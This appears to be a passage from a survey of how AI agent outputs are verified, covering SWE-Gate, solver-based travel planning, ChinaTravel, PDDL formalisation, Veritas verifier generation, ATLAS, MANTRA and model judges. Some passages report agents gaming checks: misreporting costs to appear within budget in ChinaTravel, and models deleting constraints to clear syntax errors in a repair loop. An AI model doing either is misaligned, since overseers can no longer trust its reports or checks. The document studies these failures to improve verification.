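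Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models were accepted more often than those from weaker models. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models.

The two percentages have different denominators, so both can be true. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 5% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. A wrapper's designers therefore need to measure the verifier again when they change the agent's model.

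Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so asking for more verdicts helps on some tasks but not on others. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one increased the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

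### SWE-Gate

Estimating P(U given K) requires a test for something the verifier does not check. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks from 75 open-source Python projects, with two separate sets of tests. The functional tests check whether a patch fixes the reported problem. The constraint tests check an additional requirement based on a real code reviewer's comment, such as keeping an interface compatible with older programs.

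In one task, a data export program silently accepts an unsupported data type. According to the issue, it should raise an explicit error instead. The added constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. The functional test passes any patch that raises the right kind of error, while the constraint test also checks that the message contains the type's name, "complex128".

To create a task, an agent inserts a bug into a working project and writes the tests and two reference repairs. He et al. keep the task only if four versions of the code give the expected results.

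| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Not required |
| Project with the bug | Fail | Not required |
| Bug fixed, but constraint broken | Pass | Fail |
| Bug fixed and constraint met | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows confirm that the functional test detects the bug. The third shows that a patch can fix the bug and still break the constraint, so the second test catches a failure that the first misses. The fourth shows that a single patch can pass both tests. A constraint test could still reject some other valid repair, so the researchers also inspected every task by hand.

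Four models each attempted all the tasks once, with the constraint stated in their instructions. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke the stated constraint. A wrapper that ran only the functional tests would have accepted all 644.

This percentage measures the gap between two sets of tests on these tasks only. The researchers rejected any candidate task in which every plausible fix would also satisfy the constraint, so ordinary fixes may break such constraints less often.

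SWE-Gate also does not test a retry loop. Each agent submitted one patch per task and could not revise it afterward. A wrapper that requested repairs until the functional tests passed would accept additional patches on tasks where agents had first failed, but the benchmark does not measure how often those patches would meet the constraint.

He and colleagues also ran the agents without stating the constraint, but kept the same hidden tests. This is closer to the case where nobody anticipated the constraint. Each cell gives the result without the constraint stated, then with it stated.

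| Model | Passed functional tests | Of these, met the constraint | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

When the agents' instructions omitted the constraint, about 49% of their functionally correct patches violated it. Stating the constraint increased the number of patches that passed both the functional and constraint tests from 360 to 423. Telling an agent about a requirement therefore helps even when no verifier checks it, but many violations remain.

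For every model, fewer patches passed the functional tests when the instructions included the constraint. The drop was small for GPT-5.5 and nearly 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini. He et al. suggest that the extra requirement makes the repair more complex and may steer an agent away from a simpler fix. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Agents met some kinds of constraint less often than others. Among functionally correct patches from the three stronger models, 46% to 63% met constraints that required a fix to cover more than the reported case, while 74% to 82% met constraints that required distinguishing a missing value from an empty one. A single estimate of P(U given K) can therefore be too high for one kind of unchecked constraint and too low for another.

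## Requests that state constraints the checker cannot express

A traveller can state a requirement clearly and still get a plan that ignores it, because the verifier cannot represent it. For example, TravelPlanner's script has the price of every meal, but a limit on restaurant spending is not among the five hard constraints it can check. Someone has to write a new rule for each such request, unless the system has a language in which a model can write the rule.

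### A solver that finds the plan

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner in which a language model translates each request into formulas for the solver Z3. Winston and colleagues used Z3 as a guard, but here it finds the plan instead of judging one. The model first writes a list of steps in plain language, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last is on day 2". It then turns each step into code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds formulas about them. Z3 searches for a combination that makes every formula true, so any plan it returns meets all the encoded constraints, and the system doesn't need to propose and reject plans repeatedly.

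On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, GPT-4 alone produced an acceptable plan 4.4% of the time, even with all the relevant travel information in its prompt. With the solver, GPT-4 reached 90.2% and Claude 3 Opus reached 93.9%. GPT-4 reached 97.0% when it first copied the request's details into a form with fixed fields. A form can have a field for each preference because TravelPlanner's requests come from templates and draw on the same short list of preferences. Hao and colleagues left the form out of their main comparison because describing its fields gives the model information that competing methods did not get.

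As with Winston and colleagues' guard, the formulas limit how good the result can be. Without the form, the GPT-4 version returned plans for 915 requests, and 13 of those plans failed the benchmark's grading, presumably because a formula was wrong or missing.

To test other kinds of constraint, the researchers wrote 39 requests for international trips in Christmas week. The requests could include constraints that do not appear in TravelPlanner, such as non-stop flights, particular airlines or categories of attraction. The researchers added several lines describing the new constraints to the prompt, and the model then wrote suitable steps without new worked examples. A person still had to anticipate each constraint, but did not have to program it. The paper shows a sample of these steps but does not report how often the model encoded the new constraints correctly.

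The paper's 39 requests are all impossible as stated. When Z3 finds no solution, it returns a set of conflicting constraints, and the model suggests a change, such as a larger budget or a different destination. The reported success rate of 78.6% is the share of cases in which a simulated user and the model agreed, within ten rounds, on a request that had a solution. Without the solver, the rate was 25.2%.

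Hao and colleagues also tested the system on four tasks unrelated to travel, with 25 cases of each and a short task description in the prompt. It found the best answer in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. One task was to pick a set number of different blocks with the highest total score. In two cases the model left out the formula requiring the blocks to be different, although this requirement was in the description, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

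A missing constraint is particularly dangerous when a solver is optimising. A model that writes an itinerary may choose an accessible hotel by chance, but a solver set to minimise the price will choose the hotel with four steps whenever it is the cheapest one that satisfies the formulas.

### Building a check from small functions

The language that Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, designed for their benchmark lets a model write checks that nobody prepared in advance. It has 35 small functions, most of which return a single fact about a plan, such as the cost of an activity, its type, or the distance between two places. A Python-like syntax combines them. This check, lightly tidied, limits spending on meals to 1,000 yuan:

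```
dining_cost = 0
for activity in all_activities(plan):
    kind = activity_type(activity)
    if kind in ["breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
        dining_cost = dining_cost + activity_cost(activity)
return dining_cost <= 1000
```

If the meals cost 420, 380 and 260 yuan over three days, the total is 1,060 and the check fails. To limit spending on the last day only, a model can replace the function that lists all activities with the existing one that lists the activities for a single day. The earlier example of spending no more than half the budget before the last day also needs no new function.

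The `activity_cost` function reads the price the agent wrote in the plan, so an agent could pass by writing a false price. ChinaTravel guards against this with a separate rule that compares prices with its database, one of 25 feasibility rules that also cover things like opening hours and whether a train exists. On simple requests, GPT-4o working without a solver or search program produced plans that met all the user's constraints 70.6% of the time, but none of its plans passed every feasibility rule. Shao and colleagues suspect that it was taking shortcuts, and give misreported costs as an example of how an agent can appear to meet a budget.

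A check made from reliable parts can still be wrong. The paper also includes a check that the traveller reaches Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day, but it uses a comparison sign where it needs an assignment, so it never stores the arrival time. Even with that fixed, the check would pass a traveller who never reaches Shanghai if the stored time starts at midnight and no train or flight updates it.

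### What the human requests add

ChinaTravel includes synthetic requests, which a model wrote from constraint templates, and requests written by people. The synthetic requests contain 15 types of constraint. The main set of 1,000 human requests contains 100 types, 85 of which are absent from the synthetic ones. People asked for limits on the cost or length of particular activities, for either of two places, or for a plan that avoided something. One person asked for four days in Nanjing on a budget of 1,500 yuan, not counting travel tickets and accommodation.

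These 85 types are new combinations of concepts that the language already has. The instructions to participants listed the kinds of constraint the agent could handle, and the researchers discarded requests they could not verify with their database. ChinaTravel is therefore a good test of new combinations, but it leaves out most requests that would need a new concept. For example, its restaurant records contain the name, location, price, cuisine, opening hours and recommended dishes, so a verifier could not use them to check whether there is a step at the door.

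The benchmark's own reference checks can also be weaker than the request. In one request, two people planning three days in Wuhan mainly wanted to see historic areas and try food that residents often eat. The reference checks require at least one historic site and one restaurant serving Hubei cuisine. An itinerary with one temple, one Hubei restaurant and shopping on all three days could pass. The checks also don't cover where residents eat.

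### Results on human requests

Shao and colleagues' own agent is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a language model with a program that follows explicit rules. The model translates the request into checks. A search program then builds the itinerary one activity at a time, while the model ranks candidate places. When a plan fails a check, the program backtracks and tries another option, for up to five minutes. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent, using DeepSeek-V3, produced a plan that passed everything. For the last column, the researchers supplied the correct checks instead of using the model's translation.

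| Requests | Model's own checks | Correct checks supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 300 simple synthetic requests | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| 154 human requests | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 human requests | 23.3% | 31.6% |

The best model without the search program succeeded on 4 of the 154 human requests (2.6%), compared with 57 for the agent. The abstract features this comparison, but the agent's result on the larger set of 1,000 human requests is considerably lower. When used in the agent, GPT-4o did better than DeepSeek-V3 on simple requests, at 60.6%, but worse on the 1,000 human requests, at 11.3%.

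LLM-Modulo, in which a model revises a whole plan in response to failed checks, also received the correct checks but passed only 2.6% of the 154 requests with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2% with GPT-4o. After three to five rounds, each further round fixed at most one error.

### Four ways to fail

**The language has no function for the concept.** Shao and colleagues describe how to add one, using the scenic rating of a place as an example. A developer adds a database field and a function that reads it, without changing the rest of the language. The programming is easy, but someone has to collect a rating for every place. ChinaTravel can't show how common this failure is. The researchers kept 154 of more than 250 submissions for the smaller human set, and they do not report how many of the others they dropped because the database could not verify them.

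**The model combines known functions wrongly.** Shao and colleagues compared the structure of the model's checks with the reference checks, ignoring place names. Structures that also occurred in the synthetic requests matched 93% of the time, while new structures, which made up 84% of the cases, matched 12% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 matched 63.9% of checks that used one basic concept and at most 2.2% of those that used two to five.

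These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since differently written programs can enforce the same rule. On the 1,000 human requests, the agent succeeded 233 times with its own checks and 316 times with the correct ones, a much smaller gap than the matching rates would suggest. Some of the mismatched checks were probably good enough, and some plans may have met a constraint that the agent encoded wrongly or not at all.

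Part of the damage came from a repair loop inside the translation stage. A syntax checker returned errors to the model for up to five rounds. Syntax errors fell, but the models often removed an error by deleting the constraint that contained it. With three smaller models, the number of constraints shrank from round to round. GPT-4o reached zero errors quickly, but its final programs had about two fewer constraints on average than DeepSeek-V3's. A wrapper could prevent some of these losses by rejecting any revision that drops a constraint found in the first draft.

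A model can misread a phrase that leaves a constraint implicit. "Local cuisine" means Benbang cuisine in Shanghai and Beijing cuisine in Beijing, so the right check depends on the destination. A family whose children can't eat spicy food needs a check for spiciness, which the database does not record. Shao and colleagues approximate this by excluding Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants, but a restaurant serving another spicy cuisine would still pass. In the 1,000 human requests, 78.4% of the constraint statements required this kind of inference, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner. When the researchers asked models only to fill in the missing name or category, DeepSeek-V3 got about 76% of these implicit phrases right and GPT-4o about 53%. Both scored over 90% on TravelPlanner.

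**The search fails even with correct checks.** The figures Shao and colleagues report for human requests suggest that translating requests into constraints is not the main bottleneck, although they conclude that it is. In the smaller set, the agent failed 97 requests with its own checks, and supplying correct checks rescued a net 13. In the larger set, correct checks rescued 83 of 767. Translation mattered much more on the simple synthetic requests, where correct checks rescued 64 of 142.

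Even with correct checks, the agent delivered no plan for about 42% of the requests in the smaller human set. Five minutes may be too short for the search, and some requests may be impossible. The researchers say they confirmed that each synthetic request has a solution, but do not clearly say whether they did the same for the human ones. The search also relies on the model to suggest promising places early. When the researchers ranked places at random, success fell from 45.4% to 38.3% on the smaller human set with correct checks, and from 74.0% to 30.3% on the simple requests.

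### What a larger language can fix

A larger language removes only the first of these obstacles, the missing function. The table applies all four to the traveller in a wheelchair.

| Failure | What happens | Would more functions help? |
|---|---|---|
| No function for the concept | No function returns whether an entrance has steps | Yes, if the database has this information for every hotel |
| Wrong combination | The check requires one hotel on the trip to be step-free, instead of all of them | Not directly, because the language can already express the right rule |
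| Misread phrase | "One of us uses a wheelchair" becomes a check for a lift | No, because the model has to know what the traveller needs or ask |
| Failed search | The check is right, but the program runs out of time | No, and an extra constraint can make the search harder |

A developer could reduce wrong combinations by adding single functions for common combinations, such as one that returns the total cost of meals, so that the model has less to assemble. But this only helps with combinations the developer foresaw, and a longer list of functions gives the model more opportunities to choose the wrong one.

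A failed search is also the easiest of the four to detect. The system either has no plan or has one that fails its own checks, so a wrapper can report the problem. With the other three failures, the search can finish and the wrapper can accept a plan that breaks the request. On the 1,000 human requests, the agent delivered 446 plans, of which 233 passed the reference checks. The remaining 213 are not all false acceptances, because when time ran out the agent returned the best plan it had found, even if that plan had failed one of the agent's own checks.

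### Adding one sentence to a familiar problem

ChinaTravel's requests differ in many ways, which makes it hard to measure the effect of one new constraint. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a one-sentence constraint to each of 200 standard planning problems, 100 from Blocks World and 100 from CoinCollector, in which an agent moves through a house to find a coin. The constraints fall into four categories. In the examples below, a red block sits on a blue one with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to swap the red and blue blocks, which normally takes four actions.

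| Category | What it changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The starting situation | All three blocks are on the table | Two actions are enough |
| Goal | The required final situation | All three blocks must end up on the table | Two actions are enough |
| Action | Which actions may occur, or in what order | After moving the red block, move the yellow one immediately | The plan needs six actions |
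| State | What must hold throughout the plan | No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

The researchers tested models both at writing plans themselves and at describing the problem in a formal language, from which a separate program computed the plan. The main language was PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems that lists each action's preconditions and effects. In the "PDDL with an edit" version, the model first described the problem without the constraint and then changed the description to include it. The table shows the percentage of correct plans without and with the extra sentence.

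| Method | Gemini 3 Flash, Blocks World | Gemini 3 Flash, CoinCollector | DeepSeek-R1, Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1, CoinCollector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | 98 → 59 | 93 → 57 | 91 → 54 | 89 → 49 |
| PDDL in one step | 97 → 60 | 90 → 52 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 26 |
| PDDL with an edit | 97 → 74 | 88 → 57 | 75 → 42 | 62 → 39 |

Huang and colleagues write that one sentence "consistently halves performance". This is roughly true of several weaker models, but it overstates the drop for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested. With the edit and up to three attempts to fix errors reported by the planning software, Gemini solved 76% of the constrained Blocks World problems.

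A simple constraint can require several matching changes to a PDDL description. To encode "do not stack block1 on top of block2", the annotators added a relation for forbidden pairs, a statement that these two blocks are such a pair, and a condition in the stacking action that rejects forbidden pairs. If a model makes the first two changes but omits the third, the description is still valid PDDL, so the planner runs without an error and can return a plan that puts block1 on block2.

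Error messages help only up to a point. Three attempts at fixing reported errors raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 42% to 56% on the constrained Blocks World problems. The remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning, such as missing or incorrect relations, which the planning software cannot detect.

The study also tested a more expressive language, PDDL3, which adds syntax to PDDL for constraints on the whole course of a plan. On the same constrained problems, with edits and error fixing, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74% in PDDL3 and 76% in PDDL, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in PDDL3 and 56% in PDDL. PDDL3 did worst on state constraints, which its extra syntax should have made easier to express. Huang and colleagues attribute the PDDL3 results to more syntax errors, probably because models see less PDDL3 in training.

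Familiarity with the problems also seems to have helped the models. When the researchers replaced the names of blocks and actions with meaningless labels, models could still describe the ordinary problems in PDDL about as well as before, but when the problems also included a constraint, performance fell by two-thirds or more for all four models in that test.

### Other differences between the benchmarks

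The fall from 97% on TravelPlanner to 37% on ChinaTravel's human requests does not measure the effect of new constraints, because many other things changed.

| | Hao and colleagues on TravelPlanner | Shao and colleagues on ChinaTravel's human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Source of requests | Templates, in English | People, in Chinese |
| Constraints per request | Up to 5 | Mostly 6 to 12 |
| Candidate places | Up to 244 | More than 1,200 |
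| Schedule | Meals and attractions for each day, without times | Start and end times, with local transport between places |
| Time limit for the search | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Main models | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o |

Language is probably not the main cause, since Shao and colleagues saw the same general pattern with an English version. The size of the planning problem matters more. The researchers tested TTG, a travel planner that turns constraints into equations and inequalities for an optimiser. TTG had solved 91.7% of the TravelPlanner requests, but on ChinaTravel, with the correct constraints supplied, it solved 8.7% of the simple synthetic requests and 1.3% of the smaller human set. Neither new constraint types nor translation can explain the low score on the synthetic requests, because they contain none of the 85 new types and TTG did not have to translate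 anything. Even after the researchers cut the choice to 22 places and hourly time slots, a two-day trip produced about 600,000 equations and inequalities. The optimiser found solutions within 15 minutes for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

Huang and colleagues' design avoids most of these differences because it uses the same problems with and without the constraint. But the added sentence can make a plan longer or impossible, so part of the drop may come from harder planning. Blocks World and CoinCollector are also far simpler than travel planning, and each prompt states the new constraint explicitly. Isolating the effect of novelty would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar constraints that are equally difficult to encode and satisfy. ChinaTravel's comparison, with matching rates of 93% and 12%, comes closest, but new structures often combine several concepts, and DeepSeek-V3's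 results fell sharply when a check needed more than one concept.

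## Writing a new verifier for each task

A fixed list of checks that omits step-free access will miss it on every trip until someone adds it. ChinaTravel's constraint language lets a model assemble new checks, but only from functions its designers supplied. A wrapper can instead have a model write a whole verifier for each task from the request, the rules of the domain and the available data, so that K, the set of checked constraints, changes with each request. Designers then don't have to foresee needs such as step-free access, but the model has to identify them when it writes the verifier.

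### From a request to a check

For example, a user might ask for a three-day trip for two people for less than $1,500, where one traveller uses a wheelchair. The model first extracts the requirements. The trip length, number of people and budget are explicit, while the wheelchair implies a step-free hotel entrance, an accessible bathroom and step-free transport. Domain rules add more requirements, such as a hotel's minimum stay. If the model misses a requirement at this step, the verifier won't check it.

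Next, the model chooses evidence for each requirement. Suppose the hotel database records whether each entrance is step-free, with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown", but has no information about bathrooms. The check should read the database rather than the agent's itinerary, because the agent could call any hotel "fully accessible". The model should list the bathroom as something it cannot verify.

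The model then writes the check:

```
def check_entrances(plan, hotels):
    values = [hotels[night.hotel].step_free_entrance
              for night in plan.nights]
    if "no" in values:
        return "fail"
    if "unknown" in values:
        return "unverified"
    return "pass"
```

The check needs a separate result for "unknown" values. Treating them as passes could let through a hotel with four steps, while treating them as failures would reject hotels that might be suitable. With a separate result, the wrapper can have the agent contact the hotel before booking.

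A programmer would normally test this code on one good itinerary and one bad one. But when a model writes a verifier for a new task, there may be no examples to test it on, because nobody has attempted the task yet.

### Veritas

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a coding agent writes verifiers from the task and its starting files or database. The agent does not see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempts at the task. The harness is OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with three additions.

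The first is an evidence header, which lists what the verifier will receive when it runs. For a customer-service task, this is the conversation and the database before and after it. For a software task, it is only the repaired code. If comparing the starting and final states can settle a requirement, the verifier judges it by that comparison, regardless of anything in the conversation. If no listed evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a criterion.

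One attempt at a banking task shows why the order of evidence matters. The customer gave her date of birth when asked, but the database contained no record of an identity check. The verifier written by plain OpenCode accepted either the record or a conversation containing such details, so it passed the attempt. The Veritas verifier required the record and rejected the attempt, as the official verifier did.

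The second addition is a library of 19,603 domain rules for requirements that tasks leave unstated. The agent searches the library as a set of files, uses only the rules that apply, and labels each resulting check with its rule's identifier. Veritas turns on the library only when the verifier will have access to what the agent did or said, because the rules are mostly about conduct.

The third is a set of nine authoring principles, which replace the missing tests. Under these principles, the agent should judge outcomes instead of implementation details, fail work that only claims success, and pass correct work even if its form is unexpected. Each check should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, such as matching an error's type instead of its exact wording. The agent must also deliver a verifier file and confirm that it loads.

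For example, in one scientific task, the agent under test had to write a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed this test and the reference solution passed.

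After the agent finishes, the harness runs a brief probe of the verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, the agent receives the diagnosis and gets one chance to write a replacement. The harness keeps the replacement only if it passes the probe. Because the probe has no correct solution to test the verifier on, it can catch some verifiers that are too lenient but none that are too strict. On τ²-bench, the probe checks only that the verifier file exists and loads.

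### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with each benchmark's official verifier using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
κ   = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)
```

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the verdicts match, p_V the share that the generated verifier passes, and p_L the share that the official verifier passes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

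Suppose the official verifier passes 40 of 100 attempts. A generated verifier that rejects everything agrees with it 60% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A verifier that passes 30 of those 40 attempts and 6 of the other 60 agrees 84% of the time and has a kappa of about 0.66.

The scores below count a missing verdict as a wrong one. This matters most on Terminal-Bench, where some harnesses often fail to produce a working verifier. Verifiers from a harness called pi had a kappa of 0.671 on the attempts they judged, but 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict, and counting those as wrong lowered pi's score to 0.048.

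Every harness in the comparison used the model GLM-5.2. The seven plain harnesses received the same description of the required verifier file but none of the three additions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Plain OpenCode | Best plain harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 58 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.720 |
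| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) | 0.465 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | 0.548 |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but some of the margins are small. The researchers ran each configuration once. When they repeated two configurations on τ²-bench, the scores moved by 0.083 and 0.040, so the 0.061 lead over Claude Code could be chance. They also developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table. Terminal-Bench and TB-Science are a fairer test because the researchers added them after fixing the design.

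The advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on three. The fourth, τ²-bench, gave no usable comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost no verifiers for the banking tasks under either harness.

### What each part contributes

The researchers then removed one addition at a time. The full SWE-bench score differs from the one above because it comes from a separate run.

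| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full Veritas | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 | 0.741 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| Plain OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 |

On τ²-bench, removing the authoring principles lowered the score the most. Without them, the agent wrote more checks, and these rejected more of the correct work. Removing the library also took the score below plain OpenCode's, so the header and principles did not help by themselves. The loss from removing the header was no larger than the variation between runs.

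On SWE-bench, the header mainly helped the agent deliver working verifiers. Without it, the number of attempts with no verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the remaining attempts barely changed. The verifier receives only the repaired code on SWE-bench, so Veritas never activates the library and it makes no difference.

### Rejecting correct work

The verifiers that Veritas delivers err mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the 33 reference solutions, so a wrapper using them would send back more than half of the correct solutions. Missing verdicts can explain only some of these failures to accept, since just 7 of all 189 attempts lacked one. The verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that contained no work and 89% of incomplete or corrupted solutions.

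A verifier can be too strict when the model writing it guesses the answer. One Terminal-Bench task asks for certain positions in six protein sequences and has only one correct answer. Verifiers written with two vendors' harnesses each contained a wrong guess and rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifiers checked only the format and whether each position held cysteine, the relevant amino acid, and they accepted the reference solution. But they would also accept a well-formed answer that listed the wrong cysteines. None of the seven attempts in the test had that fault, so the test did not penalise the looser check.

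### Whether the rule library covers new rules

The fall from 0.787 to 0.472 without the library shows that unstated rules matter on τ²-bench. But the relevant entries come from τ²-bench itself, so the fall is not evidence that the library covers new kinds of rule.

| Domain | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10,007 | Expert grading criteria from PRBench, a benchmark of professional questions |
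| Law | 8,821 | The same benchmark |
| Banking operations | 698 | Titles of τ²-bench's banking policy documents |
| Airline operations | 77 | Grading statements from τ²-bench airline tasks outside the evaluation |

In the τ²-bench experiment, the customer-service agent can read the company's policy, but the agent writing the verifier cannot. The library gives the agent writing the verifier part of that policy. A company that already has the policy could provide it directly, as the methods for compiling guards do.

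A related rule can help even when it doesn't cover the task directly. In one airline task, a silver member booked a basic economy ticket and wanted to use her full free baggage allowance, which was one bag. Without the additions, Claude Code looked at existing basic economy bookings, found no bags on any of them, and wrote a verifier that required zero. With the additions, it found a grading statement from another airline task that gave silver members two free bags in ordinary economy. It guessed that basic economy allowed one fewer and wrote a correct check.

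The verifier covered a rule that the library did not contain, the one for basic economy. But the rule came from the same policy and concerned the same subject, and the model still had to guess the number. Across all the τ²-bench tasks, Claude Code scored slightly lower with the additions (0.688) than without them (0.726).

The last two benchmarks Zhang and colleagues added cannot fill this gap. The verifiers for these benchmarks check only the final files, so Veritas never uses the library on them.

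The scoring also gives a generated verifier no credit for covering more than the official verifier does. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the researchers found 15 attempts that broke a task requirement but passed the official tests, and they removed these attempts because the official verdict was wrong. Removing them makes the scores more reliable but also excludes the cases in which a generated verifier could have caught a constraint the official one missed.

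A direct test would use a held-out constraint type, one kept out of the verifier's design and used only for testing. For example, researchers could delete every baggage rule from the library and then score only the baggage requirements.

### A list of constraints in words

*ATLAS* uses a language model's general knowledge to supply unstated constraints. A search agent first collects flights, hotels and restaurants. A Constraint Manager then lists constraints based on the request, the search results and common sense. For example, a budget might come from the request, a minimum stay from a hotel's record, and the need to return home from common sense.

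A planner proposes an itinerary, and a checker, also a language model, compares it with the list of constraints. If the itinerary breaks one, the planner tries again. If the checker decides that no itinerary could work with the available options, another component identifies what is missing and requests a new search. In the main experiments, the system allowed three checks for each set of search results and up to ten further searches.

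On TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a fully acceptable plan 44.4% of the time with the Constraint Manager and 30.0% without it. The planner also receives the manager's list of constraints, so some of this gain may come from better first drafts rather than better checking. The system was good at finding constraints in search results. It failed the minimum-stay rule 4 times, compared with 33 times for a version with neither checks nor repeated searches.

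Two of the benchmark's unstated rules still caused many failures: one against visiting the same restaurant twice, and one against combining flights with driving oneself. When the researchers gave these rules to the Constraint Manager, the share of acceptable plans rose from 44.4% to 59.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The system could often satisfy the rules once they were on its list, so much of the failure came from not having them there. Both rules are unusual, and a model has little basis for inferring them. Step-free access should be easier to infer from a request that mentions a wheelchair.

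ATLAS rebuilds its list of constraints whenever the user changes the request, so it can handle constraints that appear during the task. In a test that revealed them over three turns, it produced acceptable plans 32% to 34% of the time, about twice the rate of an agent without the checks. In a separate test with live web searches, its rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after two rounds of feedback about the constraints its plans had broken. A real user would have to notice the violations to give the same feedback.

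### Comparing two versions of the rules

A generated list can omit a rule without any sign of an error. One way to find such gaps is to have a model describe the rules twice, in different forms, and look for disagreements. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build benchmarks from procedural manuals.

A model reads part of a manual and invents a scenario, such as an employee requesting a monitor that is in stock. It then writes checks on the agent's tool calls. Separately, it writes a world model, which describes when the manual permits each tool and what the tool changes.

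The solver Z3 looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. If a sequence passes every check but violates the world model, a check may be missing. If a single check rejects a sequence that the world model permits, that check may be too strict. The world model can also be wrong, so a language model proposes which of the two to correct. A program applies the correction, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

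The checks might require the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker without specifying the order, while the world model permits the assignment only after the lookup. Z3 can then return a sequence that assigns the worker first. This sequence passes the checks but violates the world model's rule, which shows that the checks are missing a rule about order.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases in six domains, of which 297 passed the automatic comparison. They inspected these by hand and kept 285. Researchers building a benchmark can discard more than half of the cases because they can generate others. A wrapper has to check the task the user gave it, so it would need a person or another method whenever the two versions could not be reconciled.

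Agreement between the two versions also does not show that the rules are complete, because both come from the same part of the manual and will omit a rule that appears only elsewhere. The search for missing checks assumes that the agent follows the world model whenever it calls a tool that no check mentions, so it cannot detect a missing rule about that tool.

### Using a model as the judge

A generated program needs data in a form it can read, whereas a model judge can work from a constraint stated in words and evidence such as a guest review that mentions four steps at the door. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge for tasks in coding, robotics and medicine without training a separate one for each.

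The judge receives a task, two attempts and a written criterion, and scores each attempt on a scale with 20 levels. A conventional judge reports the score that the model considers most likely. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(g) × g, for g from 1 to 20

Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 14, and gives another attempt chances of 90% and 10%. A conventional judge would give both 15, but the weighted averages are 14.6 and 14.9, so the judge can still rank them.

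Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16, compared with 50% for guessing. Further repetitions help less because the judge tends to make the same errors on difficult cases. Combining three criteria (the task's requirements, the form of the output and signs of errors) gave 78.3%. The researchers wrote these criteria by hand, and the judge still has to infer what each task requires.

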